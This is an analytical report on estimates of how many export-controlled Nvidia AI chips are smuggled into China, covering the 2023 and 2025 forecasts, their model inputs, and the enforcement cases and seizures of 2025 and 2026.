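# How many AI chips are smuggled to China: the estimates and the evidence behind them

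## What is being counted, and the first forecasts of 2023

AI chip smuggling means moving export-controlled processors into mainland China without the licence that US law requires. An AI chip is a processor designed to train and run AI models, which mostly involves doing huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Almost all the chips in question are data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 and the H100 in 2022, followed by the H200 and the B200. The chips are usually shipped inside servers, often eight to a server.

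The United States began restricting sales of these chips to China in October 2022, but some have arrived anyway. The number matters because AI development takes large numbers of chips, and a few hundred change little. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that 25,000 a year would sustain at least one Chinese AI laboratory. By one estimate it cites, OpenAI used about that many A100s to train GPT-4.

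### Which chips, and since when

Whether a chip counts as smuggled depends on the model and the date it crossed the border. The first rule, of 7 October 2022, required a licence for chips that reached two thresholds. The first was 4,800 trillion for speed, measured as operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was 600 gigabytes a second for interconnect, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its neighbours. The rule covered the A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second; 312 × 16 is 4,992, just above the first threshold. According to C4ADS's fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), exporters have since then needed a licence for the highest-performance chips, and the government by default refuses one for China.

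Nvidia slowed the interconnect on its chips and sold the results, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. This was legal for a year, until new rules of 17 October 2023 banned both chips. The rules also extended the restrictions to more countries to stop buyers from evading them. In *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) interpret the rules as an attempt to deter chip firms from designing high-performance products for the Chinese market.

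Nvidia's next compliant chip was the weaker H20. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export that too, and the research group Epoch AI points out that this gave buyers a further reason to smuggle. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, which reopened the legal route. The Trump administration went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that it would approve sales of the H200. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. Under a rule that followed in January 2026, officials may license chips up to the H200's performance case by case, according to the think tank IFP (2026). An H200 that enters China without such a licence is still smuggled, and the permission does not extend to stronger chips such as the B200.

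So an A800 could be imported legally in September 2023 but was contraband by December. Even a complete count of the chips in China would therefore not show how many were smuggled. Grunewald and Aird cite two estimates of the number of A100s there in May 2023, one of 40,000 to 50,000 and one of 200,000. Most of those chips had entered lawfully before the first ban.

### What the numbers measure

Published figures differ partly because they measure different things. Some are counts of chips, while others are in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit of computing power equal to one H100, which allows chips of different power to be added together. Nvidia's specifications give the H100 about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B200 about 2,250 trillion, so 1,000 B200s come to roughly 2,275 H100e. The same number of A100s comes to only about 315. The conversion also depends on which specification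 is used. By arithmetic speed, an H200 counts as one H100e, even though it has more memory than an H100 and most buyers would prefer it.

Estimates may also cover different periods. One may give the amount smuggled in a single year and another the total since October 2022, which can keep growing while the yearly amount falls.

The total also depends on where along the route chips are counted. Diversion happens when chips leave the legitimate supply chain for China, and resale happens when somebody sells them to a user there. A server that a Malaysian shell company has bought for a Chinese client is already diverted while it sits in a warehouse in Malaysia, but officials may still seize it, it may break, or it may go to another buyer. Grunewald and Aird include Hong Kong and Macao in "China".

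Remote access to chips is separate from smuggling. If Alibaba set up a data centre in Indonesia, filled it with H100s and trained models on them from China, no chip would enter China. Grunewald and Aird give this example and note that it would be legal. The US House Select Committee on the CCP also lists lawful purchases, cloud access and smuggling as distinct channels. A figure for all the computing power that Chinese companies can use will be much larger than a figure for smuggling.

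### Why there is no direct count

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, is the obvious body to do the counting, but it has very few people for the job. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, found six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers. In 2021, export control officers made about 1,000 checks on the users of controlled goods in 49 countries. Inside China, Chinese law and a bilateral agreement limit what American investigators can do. Under a 2004 deal, the Chinese commerce ministry was to schedule inspection visits within 60 days of a request, but between 2005 and 2007 it met that deadline only 35% of the time.

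Sellers lose track of the chips early. Nvidia mostly sells to companies that build servers, and those servers may pass through several layers of distributors and resellers before anyone switches them on. Companies in this chain have little legal incentive to investigate later buyers. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a firm that does minimal checking and learns nothing is fairly safe from prosecution.

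There is also little evidence to find on the Chinese side. Buying and selling these chips is not a crime under Chinese law, so the police have no reason to pursue dealers for breaking American rules. Dealers have told reporters that the boxes are labelled as tea or toys, which limits the usefulness of customs papers. Researchers traced Western chips in Russian weapons using hardware that Ukrainian soldiers collected from the battlefield, but there is no equivalent source in China. Prosecutions and seizures cover only the shipments that were caught.

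Smuggled chips could still be counted in principle. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper that Tim Fist led and Grunewald co-wrote for the Center for a New American Security, proposed a registry of exported chips with random inspections. Suppose one million controlled chips are abroad and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them. A randomly chosen chip then has a 99% chance of being where it should be. The chance of missing every smuggled chip in 229 picks is 0.99 to the power of 229, or about 10%. So if 229 inspections found every chip in place, that would give 90% confidence that fewer than 10,000 were missing. But in 2023 BIS had no reliable record of where exported chips were supposed to be, so it lacked the list needed for sampling.

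Grunewald and Aird were still moderately hopeful about detection. They estimated about a 70% chance that BIS would at least suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the flow first passing 25,000 chips, though suspecting smuggling is much easier than measuring it.

### How to forecast a number nobody can observe

Grunewald and Aird had no count of smuggled chips, so they broke the total into parts and guessed at each one. In one of the two routes they modelled, China-linked actors set up small but real cloud companies in countries such as Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Vietnam. Each company orders servers in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, keeps some to serve genuine customers, and ships the rest to China. Grunewald and Aird guessed that about 2 such companies would be operating at a time, that each would buy 8,000 GPUs a year and send 80% of them on, and that about 2% of those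 would get lost on the way. Together, these guesses imply that roughly 13,000 chips a year would reach China by this route.

Multiplying one value for each input would give a single total that doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. The number of fronts could be anywhere from 0.4 (one front operating less than half the time) to 14, and the yearly order anywhere from 1,000 to 60,000. The estimate therefore uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, multiplies the values, and records the total. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a distribution of possible totals.

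Half of those simulated totals lie above the median and half below. A 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%. The 2023 forecasts mostly use 95% intervals, which leave out 2.5% at each end, so they are wider than a 90% interval from the same model. Both kinds of interval reflect only the uncertainty the modellers included. If smugglers use a route that is not in the model, the true number can easily fall outside the interval.

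In the other route, many shell companies, which exist only on paper, place small orders with Nvidia's distributors in Asia and the Gulf. Nvidia listed 21 distributors in the relevant countries. Grunewald and Aird assumed that there would be 1.7 times as many by 2025, that 60% would be selling to shell companies at any given time, and that each of those would have three such customers buying 100 GPUs a year apiece. Multiplying these mid-point assumptions gives about 6,300 chips. The simulated median is only 1,500, so the simulation evidently gives more weight to low outcomes than the mid-points suggest.

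### The forecasts of October 2023

Grunewald and Aird published their estimates for 2025 on 4 October 2023. They knew of one earlier estimate, by a researcher named Pollack, who had multiplied Nvidia's A100 output by a guess at the share that might be diverted.

| Estimate | Median (chips a year) | 95% interval | Chance of more than 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollack, A100s only | 50 | 0 to 40,000 | 3% |
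| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| Cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |
| Grunewald and Aird's overall view | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20% |

The overall view in the last row is a judgement, informed by the two simulations and by a general sense that smuggling in bulk is harder than it looks from afar. It is a lognormal distribution, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so its median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together: √(150 × 200,000), or about 5,500 chips. The average is near 30,000, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. The 5,500 figure is therefore the middle of a range whose top is more than a thousand times its bottom. Even the top is only about 4% of the five million leading chips that the paper expected Nvidia to make in 2025.

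These figures describe what would happen if China-linked actors, meaning people with at least the tacit backing of the Chinese state, set out to smuggle on a large scale and Washington took no new measures against them. The paper's estimate of actual smuggling in 2023 was much lower, in the hundreds of chips, with a 95% interval from 25 to 5,000, because Chinese firms could still buy the A800 and H800, which performed nearly as well as the banned A100 and H100. Its guess was that if enough of these were on sale, almost none of the banned chips would be smuggled.

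Thirteen days later, the United States banned exports of the A800 and H800 to China. This removed the best argument for expecting little smuggling, and cost was unlikely to deter smugglers. Grunewald and Aird had estimated that, if smugglers took no profit, the shell-company route would add about 25% to the cost of each chip and the cloud fronts about 3%.

The CNAS paper came out on 24 October. It kept the same two routes and the same condition, and concluded that China-linked actors could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. The simulated outcomes ran from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, and the paper presented them mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was plausible. Its guess for 2023 was again hundreds of chips, perhaps low thousands, and it attributed the smuggling more to independent entrepreneurs than to any state-backed network.

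In their 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist restated the 2023 forecast as a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 chips in 2024. That makes 12,500 the median, more than double the 5,500 that Grunewald and Aird had given for 2025. Little new evidence about smuggling can have appeared in the three weeks between the two 2023 papers. More likely, the lower figure includes the discount for practical difficulty and the higher one stays closer to the simulated routes. If so, the discount was a mistake, because by 2025 Grunewald and Fist had concluded that a concerted effort was under way, and their new median for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, eleven times the old one.

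## The June 2025 estimate: about 140,000 chips in 2024

In 2023 the press had reported only deals of tens of chips at a time. Between July and September 2024 four news organisations published investigations that described a much bigger trade, and Grunewald and Fist based their new estimate largely on those reports. They kept the two routes from the 2023 forecasts, shell companies and cloud fronts, but now estimated the number of chips smuggled through shell companies by multiplying the number of dealers who sell banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells.

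### What reporters found in 2024

The count of dealers came from The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024). Its reporters found more than 70 distributors openly advertising banned Nvidia chips online and contacted 25 of them. Many of the sellers they verified said they had dozens of chips to sell each month. Dealers asked $32,400 for an H100, about 30% above the usual price, and $22,500 for an A100, more than twice the usual price. Both prices had more than halved in a year as supply steadied, so evidently more than a handful of chips were available.

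Still, the trade was mostly in small lots. One student earned $100 a chip for carrying six from Singapore to China in a suitcase, and the Singapore broker who arranged the delivery avoided big orders because they were too conspicuous. The Wall Street Journal said the market was probably small compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales, and its only figure for the yearly total was the 12,500 chips forecast in 2023.

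In August, a New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, reported larger deals. It quoted a Shenzhen dealer whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Another business owner had recently shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, and showed the reporters photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million. The reporters said the overall scale of the trade was unclear.

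The Information described a $120 million order from an electric appliance company in eastern China for 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips. A Malaysian broker helped the company set up a shell company in Malaysia, with a website and an email address, and rented space in a data centre there so that any Nvidia inspectors would find the servers in place. The chips went on to China some weeks later. The analyst Gregory C. Allen testified to Congress that the same journalists had interviewed participants in eight separate H100 smuggling networks. Allen's own industry sources said large-scale H100 smuggling had begun by early 2024.

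Only the Financial Times gave a figure for the whole country. In its September report, which Low (2024) reposted, the founder of a Chinese start-up estimated that China had more than 100,000 H100s, based on how widely available they were. Nvidia never officially shipped the H100 to China, so practically all of those chips would have to be contraband. But this was one person's guess, and it covered all the chips that had arrived by then, not just those from a single year.

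The Financial Times also reported that renting a server with eight A100s cost about $6 an hour in China, 40% less than in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. This is limited evidence of smuggling, because China also had many A100s that were bought legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts purchases before the October 2022 ban at roughly 198,000. But Tom's Hardware reports that by 2026, after tighter enforcement had cut off the smuggling routes, Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones. Smuggled chips may therefore have helped keep rents down in 2024.

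Grunewald and Fist summarize the press evidence as showing "tens to hundreds of thousands" of chips smuggled in 2024. The individual deals that reporters described add up to far fewer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists five resale cases from this period, totaling about 9,300 chips: the student's 6, a Shenzhen merchant's 60, and three large sales of about 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800. Any higher figure depends on the founder's guess or on extrapolation from what dealers said they usually sold.

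### The search of Chinese marketplaces

Grunewald and Fist also ran their own automated searches for two banned chips, the H100 and H200, on the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and JD.com and on Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum that people often use as an informal marketplace. After checking each result by hand, they had 57 listings for servers and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for those selling servers and 400 for those selling cards.

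From these figures they derived a total stock of around 100,000 H100s as of December 2024 (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400). This total is poor confirmation of the model's result, although it looks independent because the model does not use the stock figures.

The averages come from the sellers on one site who chose to state a quantity, but the sum applies them to every listing on all three sites. The claimed stocks are also hard to believe. A dealer with 1,200 GPUs in servers would have 150 servers, worth about $45 million at $300,000 each, the price The Wall Street Journal reported. Its reporters had met merchants with at most dozens of chips in stock five months earlier. A seller who can order 1,200 chips from a supplier may well advertise them as stock, and if several sellers use the same supplier, the sum counts the same chips several times. Also, the number of chips on sale on one day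 in December is not the number that arrived during the year.

Grunewald and Fist concede much of this. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable and expect some listings to be fake. They also point out that large buyers would negotiate directly with suppliers and never appear on such sites, which would make the listings an undercount. They think the search mainly shows that a market exists. They use it in the model only to support the number of dealers, since it turned up about as many as the newspaper's 70.

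The paper also argues from precedent and motive. Over $570 million worth of American chips went from China to Russia in 2022 despite sanctions, up from $51 million the year before. And only two of 22 notable AI models developed entirely in China were trained on Chinese chips. Both facts make smuggling more likely, but they don't help estimate how much occurred.

### The model and its inputs

Grunewald and Fist used the ranges in this table for their new Monte Carlo simulation. The midpoints are geometric, like the median of the 2023 forecast.

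| Route | Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Dealers selling in China | 38 to 150 | 75 |
| Shell companies | Chips per dealer per month | 17 to 1,000 | 130 |
| Cloud fronts | Fronts in operation | 1 to 10 | 3.2 |
| Cloud fronts | Chips bought per front per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | 32,000 |
| Cloud fronts | Share sent on to China | 40% to 99% | 63% |

The range for dealers is roughly half to double the 70 that reporters had counted. That count could be too high because some dealers have nothing to sell or run several storefronts, and too low because some, especially the big ones, do not advertise.

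There is less evidence for the cloud-front inputs. Grunewald and Fist found five to ten mid-sized local cloud companies each in Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. They added a few Chinese providers to get about ten per country, or 40 in all, and assumed that no more than a quarter would be smuggling. They capped orders because purchases of around 100,000 chips by ByteDance and Alibaba had made the news in 2023, and a front that wanted to stay unnoticed would buy fewer. It would also keep some chips running, because low electricity use and a lack of maintenance requests would look suspicious.

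The estimate assigns a 75% chance that only the shell-company route was used on a large scale in 2024 and a 20% chance that both routes were. The remaining 5% or so covers the possibility that the whole framework is wrong, which the estimate represents as noise spread over many possible outcomes.

### Working the shell-company route by hand

If the inputs are lognormal, the median of their product is the product of their medians. For the shell-company route, that is 75 dealers × 130 chips × 12 months, or about 118,000 chips a year with unrounded midpoints. The midpoints of the cloud-front route multiply to about 63,000, but this route changes the result only moderately because the model gives it a one-in-five chance of being used at all. The full simulation has a median of about 136,000, according to Epoch AI, and the paper gives this as around 140,000.

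The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the figure of 130 chips per dealer per month, which does not come from the news reports. When Grunewald and Fist averaged those reports, they got approximately 200 chips per dealer per year, or about 17 a month. They used that average as the bottom of their range, close to the lowest plausible value, and the midpoint of the range is nearly eight times as high.

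With the press average instead, 70 dealers would sell 14,000 chips a year, a tenth of the published median and close to the old forecast of 12,500. If all 70 sold the "dozens" a month that The Wall Street Journal reported, and dozens means 24 to 60, the total would be between 20,000 and 50,000 a year.

Grunewald and Fist go higher because sales in a market like this are very uneven, so a few big sellers can account for most of the volume. Reporters had already found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. If 65 of the 75 dealers sell 200 chips a year, the other ten would each have to sell about 10,500 to reach a total of 118,000. That is more than two deals a year as large as the biggest one reported. This is possible, but adding the three large deals to the 14,000 brings the total only to about 23,000. The other 95,000 or so chips would have to come from sellers nobody had described.

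The estimate could be too low or too high. Professional smugglers who supply large companies have no reason to talk to journalists, so the biggest operations may be missing from the press average. But Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that reporters are more likely to write about a $100 million order than about a dealer who sells five chips. That would make the press average too high for an ordinary dealer. Dealers also supply each other, and if two dealers handle the same chip, multiplying the number of dealers by sales per dealer counts it twice. The Singapore broker in the Wall Street Journal's report, for example, had chip resellers among his clients.

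### How wide the range is

The paper gives the range as "anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips". The code gives a more exact range, which Epoch AI reports as a 90% interval of 17,000 to 772,000 chips, with the upper end about 45 times the lower. ChinaTalk reports almost the same figures.

Most of that width again comes from the sales per dealer. Epoch AI treats the range of 17 to 1,000 chips a month as a 95% interval. The estimate for the shell-company route alone then runs from about 19,000 to 745,000 chips, almost the same range as the full model gives, and uncertainty about sales per dealer accounts for about 86% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. Reliable sales records from a representative sample of a few dozen dealers would therefore narrow the estimate a lot more than a perfect count of the dealers, which would hardly narrow it.

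Grunewald and Fist write in one place that the evidence "strongly suggests that at least 100,000 AI chips were smuggled" in 2024, and elsewhere that a total above 100,000 is more likely than not. Only the second, weaker statement fits the model. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, a median of 136,000 and an interval of that width imply about a 60% chance that the total exceeded 100,000.

These are also counts of chips, not H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI, the model assumes that about two thirds of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s and the rest were weaker A100s, which makes the median about 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counts all 140,000 as H100-equivalents, arguing that smugglers would not bother with older chips, so its estimate of the total computing power is over a third higher.

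Epoch AI, which later reused parts of the model, also criticises how it handles dealers. Each run of the simulation draws one average sales figure and applies it to every dealer, so in one run they all sell 20 chips a month and in another they all sell 900. Epoch AI considers the resulting range unrealistically wide. Drawing a separate figure for each dealer would make the range unrealistically narrow, because high and low sellers would cancel out. Epoch AI therefore chose a method in between. All three methods have the same average sales per dealer, so the criticism applies to the width of the range and is not a reason to lower the median.

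Grunewald and Fist's own caveat is a more serious problem for the 140,000 estimate. They expect their numbers to underestimate how hard smuggling is, because they modelled the ways it could succeed and not the ways it could fail. Their model has no discount for this, unlike Grunewald and Aird's overall 2023 forecast. The model's 5% noise widens the range but does not systematically lower the total, and the inputs produce the published median without further adjustment.

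### What share of China's new computing power this would be

To show why the number matters, Grunewald and Fist estimated what share of the AI computing capacity China added in 2024 came from smuggled chips. Smuggled chips would make up 1 to 40% of the new capacity for training models, with a median of 10%, and 1 to 30% of the new capacity for inference (running trained models for users), with a median of 6%. In the web version of the summary, Grunewald and Fist say these ranges apply if the true number is "close to the median", but the ranges cover the whole 90% interval. If the true number were close to the median, the shares would be about 10% and 6%.

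The comparison rests on two main sources of supply, Nvidia's H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Reuters reported that a million H20s shipped in 2024. Each 910C combines two smaller pieces of silicon, called dies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had reportedly made 2 to 3 million of these dies for Huawei, enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million chips if 75% of the pairs survived packaging. Grunewald and Fist added their own estimate of the 910Cs that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made in 2024.

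They also adjusted for how much of its theoretical speed each chip achieves in practice. For training, they assumed 40% for the H100 and the 910C and 60% for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12% for the H100 and the 910C and 80% for the H20, because the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth relative to its modest arithmetic speed.

A rough check using ChinaTalk's conversion rates agrees with the paper's medians for both training and inference. An H20 equals about 0.15 H100e, so a million of them come to 150,000 H100e, or the equivalent of 225,000 H100s in training after the adjustment. About 940,000 910Cs, the middle of the range, come to about 720,000 H100e. Adding 103,000 H100e of smuggled chips and leaving out SMIC's production gives a smuggled share of about 10% for training. For inference, the H20s count for as much as a million H100s, and the share falls to about 6%.

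The Huawei figure may be too high for a single year, though. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, later estimated China's total supply of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs since early 2024 at about 700,000 H100e. The paper's midpoint is roughly that much for 2024 alone. If only half of those chips arrived in 2024, the same 103,000 H100e of smuggled chips would make up about 15% of the year's new training capacity instead of 10%.

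## What the cases of 2025 and 2026 show about quantity

The largest single sale that reporters described in 2024 was 4,800 chips, so Grunewald and Fist had to assume that larger operations went unreported. In 2025 and 2026, prosecutors, officials and journalists alleged several larger operations, involving from about 10,000 to 240,000 chips. At least three of these were allegedly running in 2024, the year for which the pair estimated 140,000 smuggled chips, so their assumption looks more reasonable now than it did in June 2025.

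The new figures cannot replace the estimate, because they measure different things. One is the value of servers that a company bought under false pretences, and another is the number of chips that auditors could not find. Very few of the chips have been found in China. Most sources give a dollar value instead of a number of chips. Where both are available, the price per chip is about $30,000 to $45,000, with the newest models at the top of that range, so $1 billion buys roughly 22,000 to 33,000 chips. The conversions below use those prices.

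### The Singapore fraud case

In February 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men, Alan Wei Zhaolun, Aaron Woon Guo Jie and Li Ming, with fraud over servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. Batam News Asia's *US$390M fraud case* (2025) puts the value at $390 million, which would buy about 9,000 to 13,000 chips. The authorities said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips. The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that it was also unclear whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination.

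Reports sometimes call this the Aperia case, after Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore company that was one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. Wei was its chief executive and Woon its chief operating officer. Li controlled a separate firm, Luxuriate Your Life, and faces charges from the same investigation. A tally that lists the Singapore case and the Aperia case separately would therefore count one case twice.

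Prosecutors charged a third Aperia executive, Jenny Lim, in April 2026. They allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three executives told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers (Gao, *Singapore files new charges in Nvidia chip fraud case*). In July 2026 prosecutors brought nine more charges against Wei, for a total of 11, and charged three companies in the group. Wei has pleaded not guilty and the companies deny wrongdoing. The cases were still pending in July (Alkhatib 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The $390 million figure dates from early 2025 and may not cover everything in the later charges.

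The alleged crime is lying to the server makers about who would use the servers. A conviction would make it likely that the servers went to someone other than the declared user, but it would not prove that they reached China.

Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 fiscal year is poor evidence of a much bigger flow of chips to China, because the share reflects where Nvidia sends its bills. A multinational company can pay through its Singapore office for chips that go straight to a data centre in another country. The revenue figure therefore doesn't show how many chips entered Singapore or how many went on to China.

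### The Financial Times and a billion dollars of sales

The Financial Times found that dealers sold more than $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers in about three months of 2025. At the prices above, that is 22,000 to 33,000 chips, probably nearer the lower figure because black-market buyers usually pay a premium.

If sales had continued at that rate for a year, they would have come to roughly 90,000 to 130,000 chips, close to the median for 2024. But the quarter followed the April 2025 restrictions on the H20, so sales may have been unusually high. No court has tested the finding, but it is valuable because it measures resale inside China, while most of the other large figures measure purchases outside it.

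### Super Micro

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people associated with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They are Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. The scheme allegedly began around October 2023, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Super Micro is not a defendant.

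The $2.5 billion is the value of all the servers in the alleged scheme, enough to buy about 56,000 to 83,000 chips. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly state that servers worth $510 million reached China, which is 11,000 to 17,000 chips. Anyone using the case to estimate smuggling has to make an assumption about what happened to the other $2 billion worth.

There are reasons to think much of it went to China too. The buyer was reportedly OBON, a company in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Prosecutors also allege that Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for a Commerce Department officer to inspect, because the real ones had already gone to China. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro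 Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers, which they then put on the dummies. The dummies would have been unnecessary if the real servers were in the warehouse. Still, neither argument is enough to estimate how much went to China, and some servers could be in storage or in a third country.

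Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to smuggle goods. His plea is the strongest legal confirmation so far that a scheme of this kind existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Patel reports that the trial is now set for March 2027. Shipping records presented there could narrow the gap between $510 million and $2.5 billion.

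### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to Alibaba and other Chinese customers. This is remote access, so its imports don't measure smuggling. The dispute is over whether some of the chips went on to China.

Grunewald, citing Bloomberg, puts Megaspeed's imports from 2023 to November 2025 at a minimum of 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000, which left about 50,000 missing. For comparison, Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China legally in the eleven months after Washington agreed to allow their sale.

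Accounts of the gap differ. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, the 50,000 chips are missing from the count Nvidia gave US officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through other hardware companies. If this is right, the gap may partly reflect incomplete sales records rather than a failed search. On either account, the missing chips were not necessarily smuggled.

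Nvidia's explanation changed. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its checks had found everything where it should be. In December it said it had visited more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had "counted every one". Nvidia has not published the number it found in the extra warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

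Some of Megaspeed's equipment was certainly in boxes. Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia's visits to the company's Malaysian sites had found no evidence of diversion, but that some equipment was awaiting installation. Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026) reports that Nvidia's lawyer stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the visitors inspect some of the boxes. The missing chips could therefore have been in storage, but the visitors did not confirm it.

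Nvidia says it banned sales to Megaspeed in June 2025. According to Stanciuc, Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips that November, worth about $787 million. An Nvidia spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacements. If the trade records are accurate, a company can keep acquiring large numbers of chips after Nvidia stops selling to it, and Nvidia's sales records don't show all the chips the company holds.

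Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle the matter if outsiders can check the serial numbers against import records.

The Department of Justice (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November 2026 that it was leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce then added the company and six affiliates to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms on it, over concerns about diversion, according to Shilov's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (2026). Neither step is a finding of guilt. As of 11 November, there were no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce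 Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

Hardware did turn up in China in late November, in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive who is not related to Jensen Huang. Two Chinese firms had installed chips there from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The equipment included a GB300 rack, which holds 72 chips. Its Taiwanese maker, Gigabyte, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

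Shuoyao, the firm that had pledged the rack for a loan, described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). The rack is good evidence that banned chips travel from Malaysia to China, but it accounts for only 72 chips and does not show where Megaspeed's missing 50,000 went.

### The claim of 240,000 chips

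The largest figure appeared in November 2026, when The Information reported, citing two people who know the executive Alice Huang, that Huang had played a part in shipping at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through Chinese companies. According to Grunewald's summary of the report, those companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If that is accurate, this one network handled more chips over about three years than the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024.

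The figure of 240,000 may not be an accurate count of smuggled chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) summarises a Korean broadcast based on the same reporting. According to this summary, Chinese companies either received the chips directly or rented their computing capacity, and the broadcast did not establish how many chips physically reached China. Chips that Chinese companies rented in Malaysia would not count as smuggled.

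The total may also include Megaspeed's purchases, since the network reportedly used one of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiaries, but Grunewald considers the overlap unclear. If it were complete, the 240,000 would include all 136,000 chips that Megaspeed imported, including the 86,000 that Nvidia found in its audit. At most 154,000 chips could then have gone to China by the time of the audit, and fewer if Nvidia really did find the rest of Megaspeed's chips. Adding the 240,000 to Megaspeed's 50,000 would probably count many chips twice.

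### Seizures and purchase records

Other evidence involves far fewer chips. In 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export high-performance American AI chips or move them through the country. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that customs officers at the country's main airport seized 72 servers in June 2026 and another 30 on 15 October. The paperwork for the October shipment described the servers as electric components.

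The 30 servers were worth $12.2 million, or about $400,000 each, which is a plausible price for a server with eight recent chips. If every server held eight chips, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, around 1% of the number in the alleged Super Micro scheme. Customs officials linked the seizures to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations but did not disclose the final destination. If the chips were bound for China, they count as diverted, although they never arrived.

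C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement documents and Asian trade records for individual transactions. Its September report identified at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments from Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough for 300 to 450 chips, and the average shipment cost less than one eight-chip server.

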